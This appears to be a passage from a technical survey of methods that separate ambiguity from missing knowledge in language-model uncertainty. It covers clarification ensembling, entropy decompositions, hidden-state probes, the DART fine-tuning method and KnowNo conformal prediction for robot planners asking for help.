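Grouping answers by meaning is all or nothing. "Extremely high" and "somewhat high" either fall into one group and count as identical, or into two groups and count as unrelated. Walha and colleagues replace the groups with degrees of similarity. They turn each answer into a vector, compute a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of answers, and put the similarities in an *n* × *n* matrix *K*, where *n* is the number of answers. The uncertainty is then the entropy of the eigenvalues λᵢ of *K*/*n*, known as the von Neumann entropy:

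$$H_{VN}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log_2\lambda_i .$$

Two answers with similarity *s* give eigenvalues of (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. Unrelated answers (*s* = 0) have 1 bit of entropy and identical answers (*s* = 1) have 0, the same values that grouping would give. Answers with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, for an entropy of 0.47 bits.

Walha and colleagues otherwise follow the method of Hou and colleagues. They prove that the same split into disagreement and remainder works for any concave measure of uncertainty, which includes both kinds of entropy. They generated up to ten clarifications per question and ten answers to each. On AmbigQA, ROC-AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.69 with Phi-4 but only from 0.595 to 0.604 with Llama 4 Maverick. The gains on AmbigInst were much larger, from 0.72 to 0.86 with Phi-4 and from 0.70 to 0.86 with Llama 4 Maverick. Measuring similarity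 more finely helps most when the clarifications are already good, and it can't add a reading that GPT-4o missed.

Lee and colleagues measure how much each phrase contributes to a question's ambiguity, because a single score for the whole question doesn't show which words to clarify. In one of their examples, a man in a suit walks into a bank. He might be a robber or a customer, and the bank might be a financial institution or the side of a river. Their method finds the ambiguous phrases, writes several readings of each, and has the model answer under every combination. It then divides the total ambiguity among the phrases using Shapley values, a game theory method for sharing out a joint payoff. Each phrase's share is its average contribution across every order in which the phrases could be clarified.

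In the earlier example, the robot needed to know both which cup the user wanted and which cup was safe. This rule would assign half a bit to each fact. The equal split is a convention, since neither fact helps the robot without the other. The calculation also treats the readings of different phrases as independent, so it gives a robber on a riverbank as much weight as a robber in a financial institution.

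On 150 sentence pairs from AmbiEnt, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, this method reached a ROC-AUC of 0.78 with GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 0.55 for clarification ensembling. The two methods were close on AmbigQA, where clarification ensembling reached 0.65 with GPT-5.4 mini and this method reached 0.64.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the scores help users fix a question. A language model played the user and rewrote ambiguous AmbigQA questions after seeing each method's output. With scores for individual phrases, the entropy of the answers fell by 0.04 on average, and the rewrites changed 5.5 words. With the single ambiguity score from clarification ensembling, entropy rose by 0.06 and the rewrites changed 6.8 words. With plain semantic entropy, which doesn't separate the sources of uncertainty, entropy fell by 0.03. The simulated user got no help from a score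 that identified ambiguity as the problem, and only a little from scores that identified the ambiguous phrase.

### Isolating the missing knowledge

None of these studies tests the remainder, which should reflect missing knowledge, as a separate score. Hou and colleagues illustrate it with a few questions, and Walha and colleagues evaluate only ambiguity and total uncertainty.

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) measures uncertainty from knowledge gaps directly. Its method, iterative prompting, asks the question once, adds the answer to the prompt as one possible answer, and asks again. Seeing one correct answer should not affect a model that has learned several, but a model that lacks the knowledge tends to repeat whatever answer the prompt contains.

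Suppose a question has two correct answers and the model gives each half the time, even when the prompt includes its first answer. The mutual information between its first and second answers is then 0 bits. Now suppose the model is guessing between two dates. It gives each half the time at first, but repeats its first answer 90% of the time when the prompt includes it. The mutual information is then 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Both questions have an entropy of 1 bit in the first round, so only the second round distinguishes them.

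The mathematical argument assumes that correct answers are independent, so that learning one doesn't make another more or less likely. The mutual information is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the model's answer pairs and any distribution in which the paired answers are independent. Under the assumption, the model's distribution is at least this far from the true one, so the mutual information is a lower bound on the model's error. This bound can be zero even when the model is wrong, for example when it gives the same wrong answer every time.

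The assumption fits a question with several correct answers better than it fits an unclear request. Telling the model that one answer to the World Series question is "the Yankees" also hints that the question is about teams. If the model then repeats "the Yankees", the method counts an ambiguity as missing knowledge.

Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, repeat the same question and compare the answers. When they asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some answers named Robert Borden, noting that he served until July, and others named Arthur Meighen, noting that he took office in July. The answers agree on the facts, so the disagreement comes from the ambiguous phrase "in 1920". Another ten answers, to a question about energy in a battery-powered flashlight, split evenly because the model lacked a fact, and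 half of them treated the battery as a store of electrical energy instead of chemical energy.

An auxiliary model makes these judgements automatically. The model under study answers each question ten times, and questions whose answers have an entropy above 0.89 bits go to the auxiliary model, so a 6–4 split between two answers (0.97 bits) passes and a 7–3 split (0.88 bits) doesn't. The auxiliary model reads the ten answers, which the prompt attributes to a character called Tom, and decides whether they vary because the question is unclear, because Tom lacks knowledge, or for both reasons. If knowledge is missing, another call identifies the specific missing concept. Each question therefore takes between 10 and 12 model calls.

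Nan and colleagues checked the labels by rewriting each question more clearly and measuring how much the entropy fell. They used o1-mini as the auxiliary model. Before filtering, the test set had 2,002 questions from AmbigQA and 500 from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

| Dataset | Answering model | Labelled ambiguous | Labelled both | Labelled missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
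| AmbigQA | Llama 3 8B | 37% | 28% | 24% |
| AmbigQA | GPT-3.5 | 42% | 32% | 30% |
| OpenBookQA | Llama 3 8B | 67% | 54% | 52% |
| OpenBookQA | GPT-3.5 | 28% | 24% | 24% |

In every row, uncertainty falls most for the questions labelled ambiguous, and the order stayed the same when Llama 3 8B diagnosed its own answers. But clarification also removed between a quarter and a half of the uncertainty on questions labelled as missing knowledge. Some of that fall probably comes from how Nan and colleagues selected the questions. They picked ones whose first ten answers disagreed strongly, so ten new answers to the same unchanged question would tend to disagree less. They don't report how much uncertainty falls when the question is repeated unchanged. They also didn't check the labels against AmbigQA's, which they consider subjective, and they acknowledge that they can't say how often the auxiliary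 model is right without correct labels.

To test the effect of supplying missing facts, the researchers used physics and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test. They searched the web for the concept the auxiliary model had named and put the resulting passage before the question. On the high-uncertainty questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30% to 72% in physics and from 37% to 74% in chemistry. Llama 3 8B improved only from 28% to 35% in physics and from 31% to 36% in chemistry. In a second version, an explanation written by o1-mini replaced the web passage, and GPT-4o improved from 36% to 50% in physics and hardly at all in chemistry. Most of GPT-4o's gain therefore seems to depend on the search. Measuring how much the auxiliary model's diagnosis contributed would require a comparison that uses the question itself as the search query.

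Nan and colleagues also inspected 40 of these questions by hand. The models still got 23 wrong even when given the passage, usually because of faulty logic or slips in a long calculation, which looking up a fact doesn't fix.

Clarification ensembling can detect ambiguous questions that the filter misses. If the model always interprets a question about the World Series as being about teams, its ten answers agree, the entropy is zero, and the filter never passes the question to the auxiliary model. A clarifying model that also generates an interpretation about players would reveal the ambiguity.

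### Predicting wrong answers

Finding ambiguous questions is a different task from predicting which answers will be wrong. Hou and colleagues tested the second task on 200 factual questions from Natural Questions and 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Their score was the total entropy over all versions of a question, without separating the two sources of uncertainty. On Natural Questions, it had a ROC-AUC of 0.72, against 0.64 for semantic entropy and 0.70 for the model's stated confidence. On GSM8K, it had 0.90, against 0.88 and 0.58.

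The same is true of Walha and colleagues, who used 300 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, another factual dataset. On TriviaQA, their total score reached 0.92 with Phi-4, compared with 0.86 for the best score from the original question alone. With Llama 4 Maverick, the two scores were 0.85 and 0.74. On Natural Questions, the total score was slightly lower than the best original-question score with Phi-4 (0.82 against 0.83) and higher with Llama 4 Maverick (0.75 against 0.72). The improvements on TriviaQA are sizeable, but the methods used very different numbers of answers.

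| Method | Answers per question | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | grouping the answers |
| Hou and colleagues, with five clarifications | 50 | writing clarifications, grouping |
| Walha and colleagues | up to 100 | one call for all clarifications, computing similarities |
| Lee and colleagues, with two ambiguous phrases | 45 | finding phrases, writing readings, grouping |
| Nan and colleagues | 10 | up to two diagnostic calls |

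A score based on a hundred answers could beat one based on ten simply because it has less sampling error. Hou and colleagues include one fairer comparison, in which the model answers the same question after five different sets of worked examples. This approach scored 0.70 on Natural Questions and 0.88 on GSM8K, within about two points of their own method. Varying the prompt in almost any way may provide most of the benefit.

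Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, do test separate scores as predictors of error. They distinguish three sources and vary one at a time:

- For input ambiguity, GPT-5 nano writes five paraphrases and the model answers each once.
- For knowledge gaps, five copies of the model answer the original question. Each copy has a small set of added parameters, called a LoRA adapter, trained from a different random starting point.
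- For decoding randomness, one model answers the original question five times, with some randomness in its choice of words.

Each score is the entropy of the five answers after grouping by meaning. A question takes 15 answers and a call to write the paraphrases, and the adapters need training beforehand. Taparia and colleagues note that the sources overlap, so the scores don't add up to a total. This is how well each one ranked wrong answers above right ones, as ROC-AUC:

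| Dataset | Model | Input ambiguity | Knowledge gaps | Decoding randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The knowledge score does no better than chance on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. This may be because the five adapters, which were trained briefly on the same data and attached to the same model, agree with one another whether they are right or wrong. That explanation fits Kirsch's finding that differences between large models tend to collapse.

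The input score predicts errors on TriviaQA fairly well, but it probably doesn't measure ambiguity. Its paraphrases preserve a question's meaning, including any ambiguity. For example, the paraphrase "Who holds the record for World Series wins?" could refer to a team or a player, just as the original could. The score measures whether rewording a question changes the answer, which can happen because the model is unsure of a fact. One example asks which Lloyd Webber musical opened in the United States on 10 December 1993. With a full date, the question appears to have a single answer, yet its input ambiguity is 0.72.

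Two such scores may still work better together than either alone. Taparia and colleagues sorted the TriviaQA questions into thirds by input score and by decoding score. The model was wrong on 17% of the questions low on both scores and 83% of those high on both. They don't report the ROC-AUC of the combined scores or compare it with that of a single entropy taken over all the answers.

This paper is the only one of these studies to report calibration for separate scores. The best ECE was 0.22, for the input score with Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA, and the values on GSM8K ran from 0.81 to 0.93. Entropy isn't a probability, so the scores were first rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the ECE depends heavily on that rescaling. An average gap of 0.9 on GSM8K also means that the scores were close to 0 while nearly every answer was marked wrong, or close to 1 while nearly every answer was marked right.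 A fault in how long mathematical answers were marked could produce this gap. The paper describes two marking rules, one based on overlapping words and one based on meaning.

Nan and colleagues measured calibration only for single scores. They took the share of ten answers that agreed with the most common one as the model's confidence. With Llama 3 8B, this method had an ECE of 0.05 on GSM8K and 0.14 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.15 and 0.28 for the model's stated confidence. Its Brier scores were also better, at 0.08 and 0.19 compared with 0.18 and 0.28. The method needs no clarifications or second model, so any claim that separating the sources of uncertainty improves calibration should be compared with it.

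## Tests on known ambiguity and on the model's internal states

Agreement among repeated answers is a sensible confidence score when a question has one right answer. When it has several, a model that knows them all may give a different one each time. Suppose a user asks the kitchen robot for any clean cup, and the blue and white cups are both clean. The robot may split its probability evenly between them, but it isn't missing any knowledge and doesn't need to ask the user which one to bring.

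Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested whether uncertainty scores still track missing knowledge when questions are ambiguous. Most did only slightly better than chance.

### A reference distribution from Wikipedia

The test required knowing how a fully informed model would spread its answers. The researchers started from AmbigQA and *MAQA* (2024), a dataset of questions with several correct answers, and reworded each question to ask for only one, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" They then searched 65 million short passages of English Wikipedia for ones containing both a keyword from the question and one of the answers. A passage can mention Steve Jobs and Apple without saying that he founded the company, so a language model checked that each passage stated the fact.

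For the fire triangle, 31 passages supported heat, 32 fuel and 25 oxygen. The reference probabilities are therefore about 35%, 36% and 29%, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. Tomov and colleagues dropped questions with an unsupported answer, which left 468 from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

Word counts are an odd stand-in for the truth, but Tomov and colleagues defend them with earlier evidence that models' answer probabilities follow the frequency of facts in training text. Two other text collections gave similar distributions. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), which reuses the datasets, adds that the counts don't depend on any model's predictions. However, Tomov and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that a model with unlimited data would converge to these frequencies.

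### How far the scores fell

With a reference distribution *p*\*, the model's total uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(p^*,p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{ambiguity}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{missing knowledge}}.$$

Here *p* is the model's distribution, estimated from 30 sampled answers grouped by meaning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when *p* matches the reference distribution and grows as the two differ more.

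Tomov and colleagues tested three families of scores on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each with and without instruction tuning. The first family uses the model's outputs, the second measures disagreement among the three models, and the third uses probes. Probes are small classifiers or regressions trained on a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer before choosing the next token. The table gives the probability that a score correctly ranks two questions by how much knowledge the model is missing, so 0.50 is chance. Each cell shows the range over the models.

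| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA (reworded) | AmbigQA (reworded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Similarity-weighted entropy | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
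| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Iterative prompting's performance fell along with that of the other methods, although Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues designed it for questions with several right answers. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the uncertainty scores were wrongly higher where the model knew more.

The problem was worse in larger models. With untuned Gemma 3 models, semantic entropy's score on TriviaQA rose from 0.78 at 1 billion parameters to 0.93 at 27 billion, but on MAQA it fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Tomov and colleagues suggest that the small model often has no knowledge of any of the answers, so its outputs vary widely and high entropy still indicates a knowledge gap, whereas the larger model's entropy is more likely to reflect the variety of right answers.

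### Why one distribution isn't enough

Two invented questions, each with two possible answers, show the cause. One question has a single right answer, and the other has two right answers that are equally likely in the reference.

| Right answers | Model's probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Missing knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 50% / 50% | 1 | 1 |
| two | 50% / 50% | 1 | 0 |
| one | 99% / 1% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
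| two | 99% / 1% | 0.08 | 2.33 |

With one right answer, entropy and missing knowledge fall together. With two, they move in opposite directions.

Tomov and colleagues prove a general version of this. When there is one right answer, missing knowledge equals −log *p*(right answer). High entropy means that no answer, including the right one, has a high probability. Low entropy is less reliable because the model may be confidently wrong, but a model with a small average loss can't make that mistake often. Suppose its average loss is 0.3 bits and it puts at least 95% on one answer for 80% of questions. When it is confidently wrong, the right answer gets at most 5%, so the loss is at least −log₂ 0.05 = 4.32 bits. At most 0.3/(4.32 × 0.8) = 9% of its confident answers can therefore be wrong.

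Neither argument works when the number of right answers is unknown. For any distribution the model produces, one possible reference distribution matches it exactly and another differs from it by at least log *K*, where *K* is the number of possible answers. A formula that uses only the model's distribution therefore cannot determine which reference is true.

Using several models doesn't solve this. Suppose one model puts all its probability on heat, another on fuel and a third on oxygen. Their disagreement reaches its maximum of 1.58 bits, but their average gives each answer a probability of one third. If the reference distribution does too, the group as a whole has no knowledge gap.

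The obstacle is that the agent has no estimate of how ambiguous the question is. Tomov and colleagues note that if the reference distribution were known to be nearly uniform, entropy would be informative again, but a low value would be the warning. This is a good argument for estimating ambiguity separately, since an agent needs that estimate to interpret its entropy. Separation could therefore improve ranking as well as the choice of remedy.

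### Wrong answers and unclear questions

These scores may still predict wrong answers, despite their collapse. One AmbigQA question asks for the name of one princess in *Frozen*, and the reference gives Elsa 67% and Anna 33%. A model that always says "Elsa" is always right, but its measured error is about 1.3 bits because Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 1% to a right answer that never appears in the samples. Similarly, a robot asked to fetch any clean cup would succeed even if it always chose the blue one.

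The questions also involve no instruction uncertainty, because Tomov and colleagues deliberately study ambiguity that a clarification can't remove.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three related questions, using GPT-5 to do the rewriting and people to check the results. One question in each set has a single right answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one leaves out so much context that nobody could answer it without asking for more. They then judged whether each response was right, counting a response to the third kind of question as right only if the model asked for clarification.

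They ran 16 scoring methods on five models, including the closed model GPT-4.1. Their measure, the prediction–rejection ratio, rejects the most uncertain responses first, up to 75% of them, and tracks the quality of the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. These are averages over the five models:

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus unclear questions | All three types |
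|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

All 16 methods did worse when questions had several right answers or were unclear, but none dropped to chance. Semantic density, which combines token probabilities with similarity of meaning, was the best method on questions with one right answer, but it declined more than most methods on the other questions. Stated confidence lost over half its value on questions with several right answers. These results are milder than those of Tomov and colleagues, and more relevant to an agent that needs to predict failure.

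Goloburda and colleagues report that questions with several right answers and unclear questions cause opposite errors. Several right answers spread out the model's probability and make a good response look risky. An unclear question can make a bad response look safe if the model settles on one reading. *MAQA* had already reported a sign of this. In its tests, uncertainty scores lost much more accuracy on questions with several answers than on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions, most of which still seem to ask for a single answer.

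The drop in performance on unclear questions may be partly due to the grading. Goloburda and colleagues want uncertainty scores to be high on every unclear question, but a response that asks for clarification is graded as correct. A method that gives such a response a high uncertainty score is therefore penalized.

### Probes for what a larger model knows

A model's hidden states might distinguish missing knowledge from ambiguity even when its answer probabilities do not. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) looks for this distinction in predictions of single tokens. The next word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" is nearly fixed, so a model that is unsure of it lacks knowledge. After "Vänern is", many continuations are reasonable, so a model can be unsure of the next word without lacking knowledge.

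The true next-token probabilities of ordinary text are unknown, so "Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models" used a larger model's predictions as a substitute. The study selected tokens where Llama 7B had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits and measured the entropy of Llama 30B or 65B at the same position. If the larger model was almost certain, the study labelled the small model's uncertainty as missing knowledge. If the larger model's entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits, it labelled the uncertainty as inherent in the text. It then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the small model's hidden states alone.

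On new Wikipedia articles, the probe reached a ROC-AUC of 0.94 for the 30B model and 0.93 for the 65B model. Using the small model's own entropy as the predictor gave 0.54 for both. Probes trained on Wikipedia reached ROC-AUCs between 0.79 and 0.88 on code, European Parliament proceedings and a question-and-answer site. With the smaller Pythia models, the ROC-AUC on code was only 0.67.

The comparison with entropy is somewhat unfair because all the tokens had similar entropy. Ahdritz and colleagues chose them that way to make sure the probe wasn't just copying the small model's entropy. They also left out tokens on which the larger model was moderately sure. When those were included, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

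The method also labels a fact unknowable if both models lack it. An agent that trusted a probe trained on these labels might not look up a fact that is in every manual but that the larger model had never learned.

They also tried a method that needs no training and resembles iterative prompting but works on single tokens. It scored between 0.61 and 0.71 with Llama models but failed with Pythia.

The probes of Tomov and colleagues did much worse, at 0.56 to 0.65 on questions with several answers. Their task was harder, because the probes had to rank whole questions by distance from a reference distribution, with no cases removed from the middle. Tomov and colleagues conclude that hidden states contain nothing useful beyond the model's answer distribution, but their results don't fully support this. On MAQA, the linear probe beat every output score and the disagreement score with all six models,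 usually by a few hundredths. On AmbigQA, it did worse than semantic entropy with the three untuned models. The probes had an advantage on MAQA, because Tomov and colleagues trained them on examples with known amounts of missing knowledge, while semantic entropy gets no training.

### A direction for ambiguity

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, searched hidden states for ambiguity itself. They used 907 pairs of sentences from AmbiEnt, each made of an ambiguous sentence and a minimal rewrite that settles its meaning. For instance, "John and Anna are married" becomes "John and Anna are married to each other". For each layer of the model, they averaged the difference in hidden states:

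$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\mathbf{h}(x_i^{\text{ambiguous}})-\mathbf{h}(x_i^{\text{clear}})\bigr).$$

They computed one such direction for each of four types of ambiguity. To check that a direction was related to ambiguity, they added it to the hidden states, subtracted it from them, and measured how much the model's answer to "Is this sentence ambiguous?" changed. They kept the layer where the change was larger for ambiguous sentences than for their clear rewrites, which was usually in the lower middle of the model.

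Steering means adding a direction to a model's internal states while it runs. In one example, a model was asked when the current Dalai Lama was born. After steering towards ambiguity, it still answered 1935, but its stated confidence dropped from 5 to 4 out of 5. It called the question slightly ambiguous and justified this by inventing a successor chosen in 2011. Steering can evidently make a model report ambiguity that isn't there.

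Nikas and colleagues got more from fine-tuning. Their method, DART, trains a LoRA adapter with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,\bigl\|(I-P)(\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{h}_0)\bigr\|^2 .$$

The first term rewards right answers. The second penalises changes from the original hidden state **h**₀, except along the ambiguity directions, which the projection *P* picks out. The weight λ is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Training on questions the model already answers well therefore mainly limits changes to its hidden states, while training on the others mainly teaches it the answer.

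They tested seven open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on AmbigQA and two multiple-choice sets, MMLU and TruthfulQA. The table gives the AmbigQA results for Llama 3.3 70B, with confidence taken from token probabilities. Calibration error here is a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on a choice of bins. The usefulness score combines calibration with the value of the decisions the confidence supports. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.

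| Method | Calibration error | Usefulness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| LoRA without the penalty | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 92% of the fall in calibration error. The ambiguity directions account for the rest, and the test with random directions suggests that this effect is real. Using the ambiguity directions gives slightly worse answers than ordinary fine-tuning and almost no change in usefulness. On the multiple-choice sets, DART was also better calibrated than plain LoRA across the models, though the gains were generally smaller for stated confidence.

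The original model matched an annotated answer on 43% of the questions. Its calibration error was 0.54, so its average confidence must have been close to 97%. Relabelling can correct such uniform overconfidence. Nikas and colleagues found that four standard relabelling methods substantially reduce the error without changing the model. Adding DART often improved the result further. By contrast, the gain in usefulness from steering remained after relabelling in only one of the seven models.

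Nikas and colleagues say that good results with DART don't prove that they have isolated a representation of ambiguity. Their directions cover sentences with several readings but not vague requests. They also didn't compare ambiguity with difficulty or general uncertainty, either of which might work as well or better. The clear versions in their sentence pairs often contain extra words, so a direction may partly reflect how explicit a sentence is.

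DART also produces a single confidence number. It provides evidence that information about ambiguity can help train such an estimate, but it doesn't show whether an agent would benefit from reporting separate estimates for knowledge gaps and ambiguity.

### Models that outsiders can't open

Hidden states probably retain some of the information that the answer distribution loses. The evidence for this is strong for single tokens but weak for whole questions. Goloburda and colleagues tested only output scores, and no one has yet compared probes with output scores on a dataset like theirs.

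Users of a closed model can't train a probe on its hidden states, steer it or apply DART. They have to rely on output signals, which Goloburda and colleagues found unreliable on mixed questions.

The proof by Tomov and colleagues applies to formulas that take only the model's answer probabilities. A method that also uses the request can estimate the request's ambiguity by detecting words such as "name one of" or by writing out several readings, as clarification ensembling does.

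A probe on an open model might detect ambiguity for a closed planner, because whether "the cup" could mean either of two cups on the counter depends on the words and the scene. Nikas and colleagues give a similar reason for studying ambiguity: the same examples work for any model, while missing knowledge differs between models. An open model's uncertainty about the metallic rim is therefore weak evidence about the closed planner's knowledge.

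The probes of Ahdritz and colleagues partly bridge that gap, since they use a small model's hidden states to predict a larger model's confidence. But both models came from the same family and shared training data, and training the probe required the larger model's token probabilities. For most closed models, the company that runs the model would have to compute a probe's score and return it with each answer. Users could then check the score's calibration against their own record of successes and failures, without seeing the hidden states.

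## Robot planners that use one measure for both sources

Robot researchers have calibrated planners' scores against records of past tasks since 2023, when Ren and colleagues introduced KnowNo. A KnowNo robot applies a single threshold to its planner's probabilities and asks for help when several actions pass it, whether the instruction is unclear or the planner doesn't know which action is right.

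### How KnowNo decides when to ask

The planner reads the instruction and a list of the objects in view, then writes four different next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The planner then chooses a letter, and KnowNo reads the probability it gives to each one. KnowNo lists every option whose probability reaches the threshold. If the list has exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot shows the list to the user, who picks the right option, or stops the robot if that option is missing.

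The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any model's scores into sets of answers that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. The designer collects *N* calibration tasks with known right options. Each task's score is one minus the probability *f* that the planner gave to the right option:

$$\kappa_i = 1-f(x_i)_{y_i}.$$

For an acceptable failure rate ε, the cut-off and the list of options *C* for a new task *x* are

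$$\hat q=\mathrm{Quantile}\!\left(\kappa_1,\dots,\kappa_N;\ \tfrac{\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil}{N}\right),\qquad C(x)=\{y: f(x)_y\ge 1-\hat q\}.$$

The cut-off is therefore the ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest score. Here are ten invented calibration tasks, sorted by score:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of right option | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
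| Score | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

For 80% success, ε is 0.2 and ⌈11 × 0.8⌉ = 9. The ninth smallest score is 0.70, so the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30. If the user asks for "the cup" and the planner gives the blue cup 0.48 and the white cup 0.45, both pass, so the robot asks which one to bring. If the user asks for the sponge and the planner gives it 0.90, the robot fetches it.

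The method works because a new task from the same source is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the order of scores. It has a 9/11 (82%) chance of taking one of the first nine, in which case the right option passes the threshold. This holds even if the planner's probabilities are badly wrong. But ten tasks are too few for a 95% target, because the formula would require the eleventh smallest of ten scores. The robot would then have to keep every option and always ask.

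### What the guarantee covers

The 82% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new tasks. A particular set of ten may give a much lower rate, and about one set in a hundred would give 50% or less. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 calibration tasks and a stricter cut-off. To be 99% sure of reaching 85%, a designer with 400 tasks has to aim for an average of about 89%. Labelling the 400 tasks took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for multi-step ones.

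The guarantee also holds only on average, over tasks like those in the calibration set. Suppose 80% of a robot's tasks are familiar and the right option passes the threshold in 95% of them, while the other 20% are unfamiliar and that option passes in only 25%. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 81%. The robot meets its 80% target but fails three out of four unfamiliar tasks.

As a risk estimate, the guarantee gives every task the same number, like the constant score in the earlier ten-task example. It also doesn't calibrate the planner's own probabilities, so an option that just passes a threshold of 0.30 need not be right 30% of the time. KnowNo doesn't output a confidence score, so when Yin and colleagues used it and introspective planning as baselines for their own method, CURE, they had to use the probability of KnowNo's top option as its confidence.

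Tasks completed with help count as successes here, so a robot that asked about everything would meet any success target. The guarantee also assumes that the user always answers correctly, the text describes the scene correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen action.

Tasks with several steps need a further adjustment. If each of five independent steps were right 85% of the time, all five would be right only 44% of the time. Ren and colleagues score each calibration run by its weakest step, where the right action had the lowest probability. If that step passes the threshold, every other step does too, so the guarantee covers the whole run.

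The researchers compared KnowNo with other methods on real robots in two settings. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot fetched or disposed of objects, with a target success rate of 85%. At a table, a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps, with a target of 75%. One of the other methods adds options, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability passes a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that the method would match KnowNo's rate of correct plans.

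| Setting | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Cumulative total | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Never ask | 62% | 51% | never |
| Table | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Table | Cumulative total | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Table | Never ask | 41% | 38% | never |

KnowNo reached the same rate of correct plans with fewer questions. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of action but not the robot's grip. The table robot asked for help in 92% of its runs.

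### Why a long list has no single cause

Suppose the user asks for the blue cup, whose rim looks metallic. The planner gives 0.48 to heating it and 0.45 to telling the user it may be unsafe. Both options pass the 0.30 threshold, just as the two cups did, so the robot asks the user to choose. The guarantee assumes the user can answer, but they may not know whether the cup is safe.

Ren and colleagues compared planners and found that the list of options depends on the model. The kitchen tasks, the clarity of the instructions and the target were the same for both models. With Google's PaLM 2, lists averaged 2.22 options and the robot asked for help in 67% of tasks. With GPT-3.5, lists averaged 2.50 options and the robot asked in 86% of tasks. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the letters D and E over A and B, a bias unrelated to the user's wishes or to knowledge of kitchens. Conformal prediction compensated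 for the weaker planner by having the robot ask more often.

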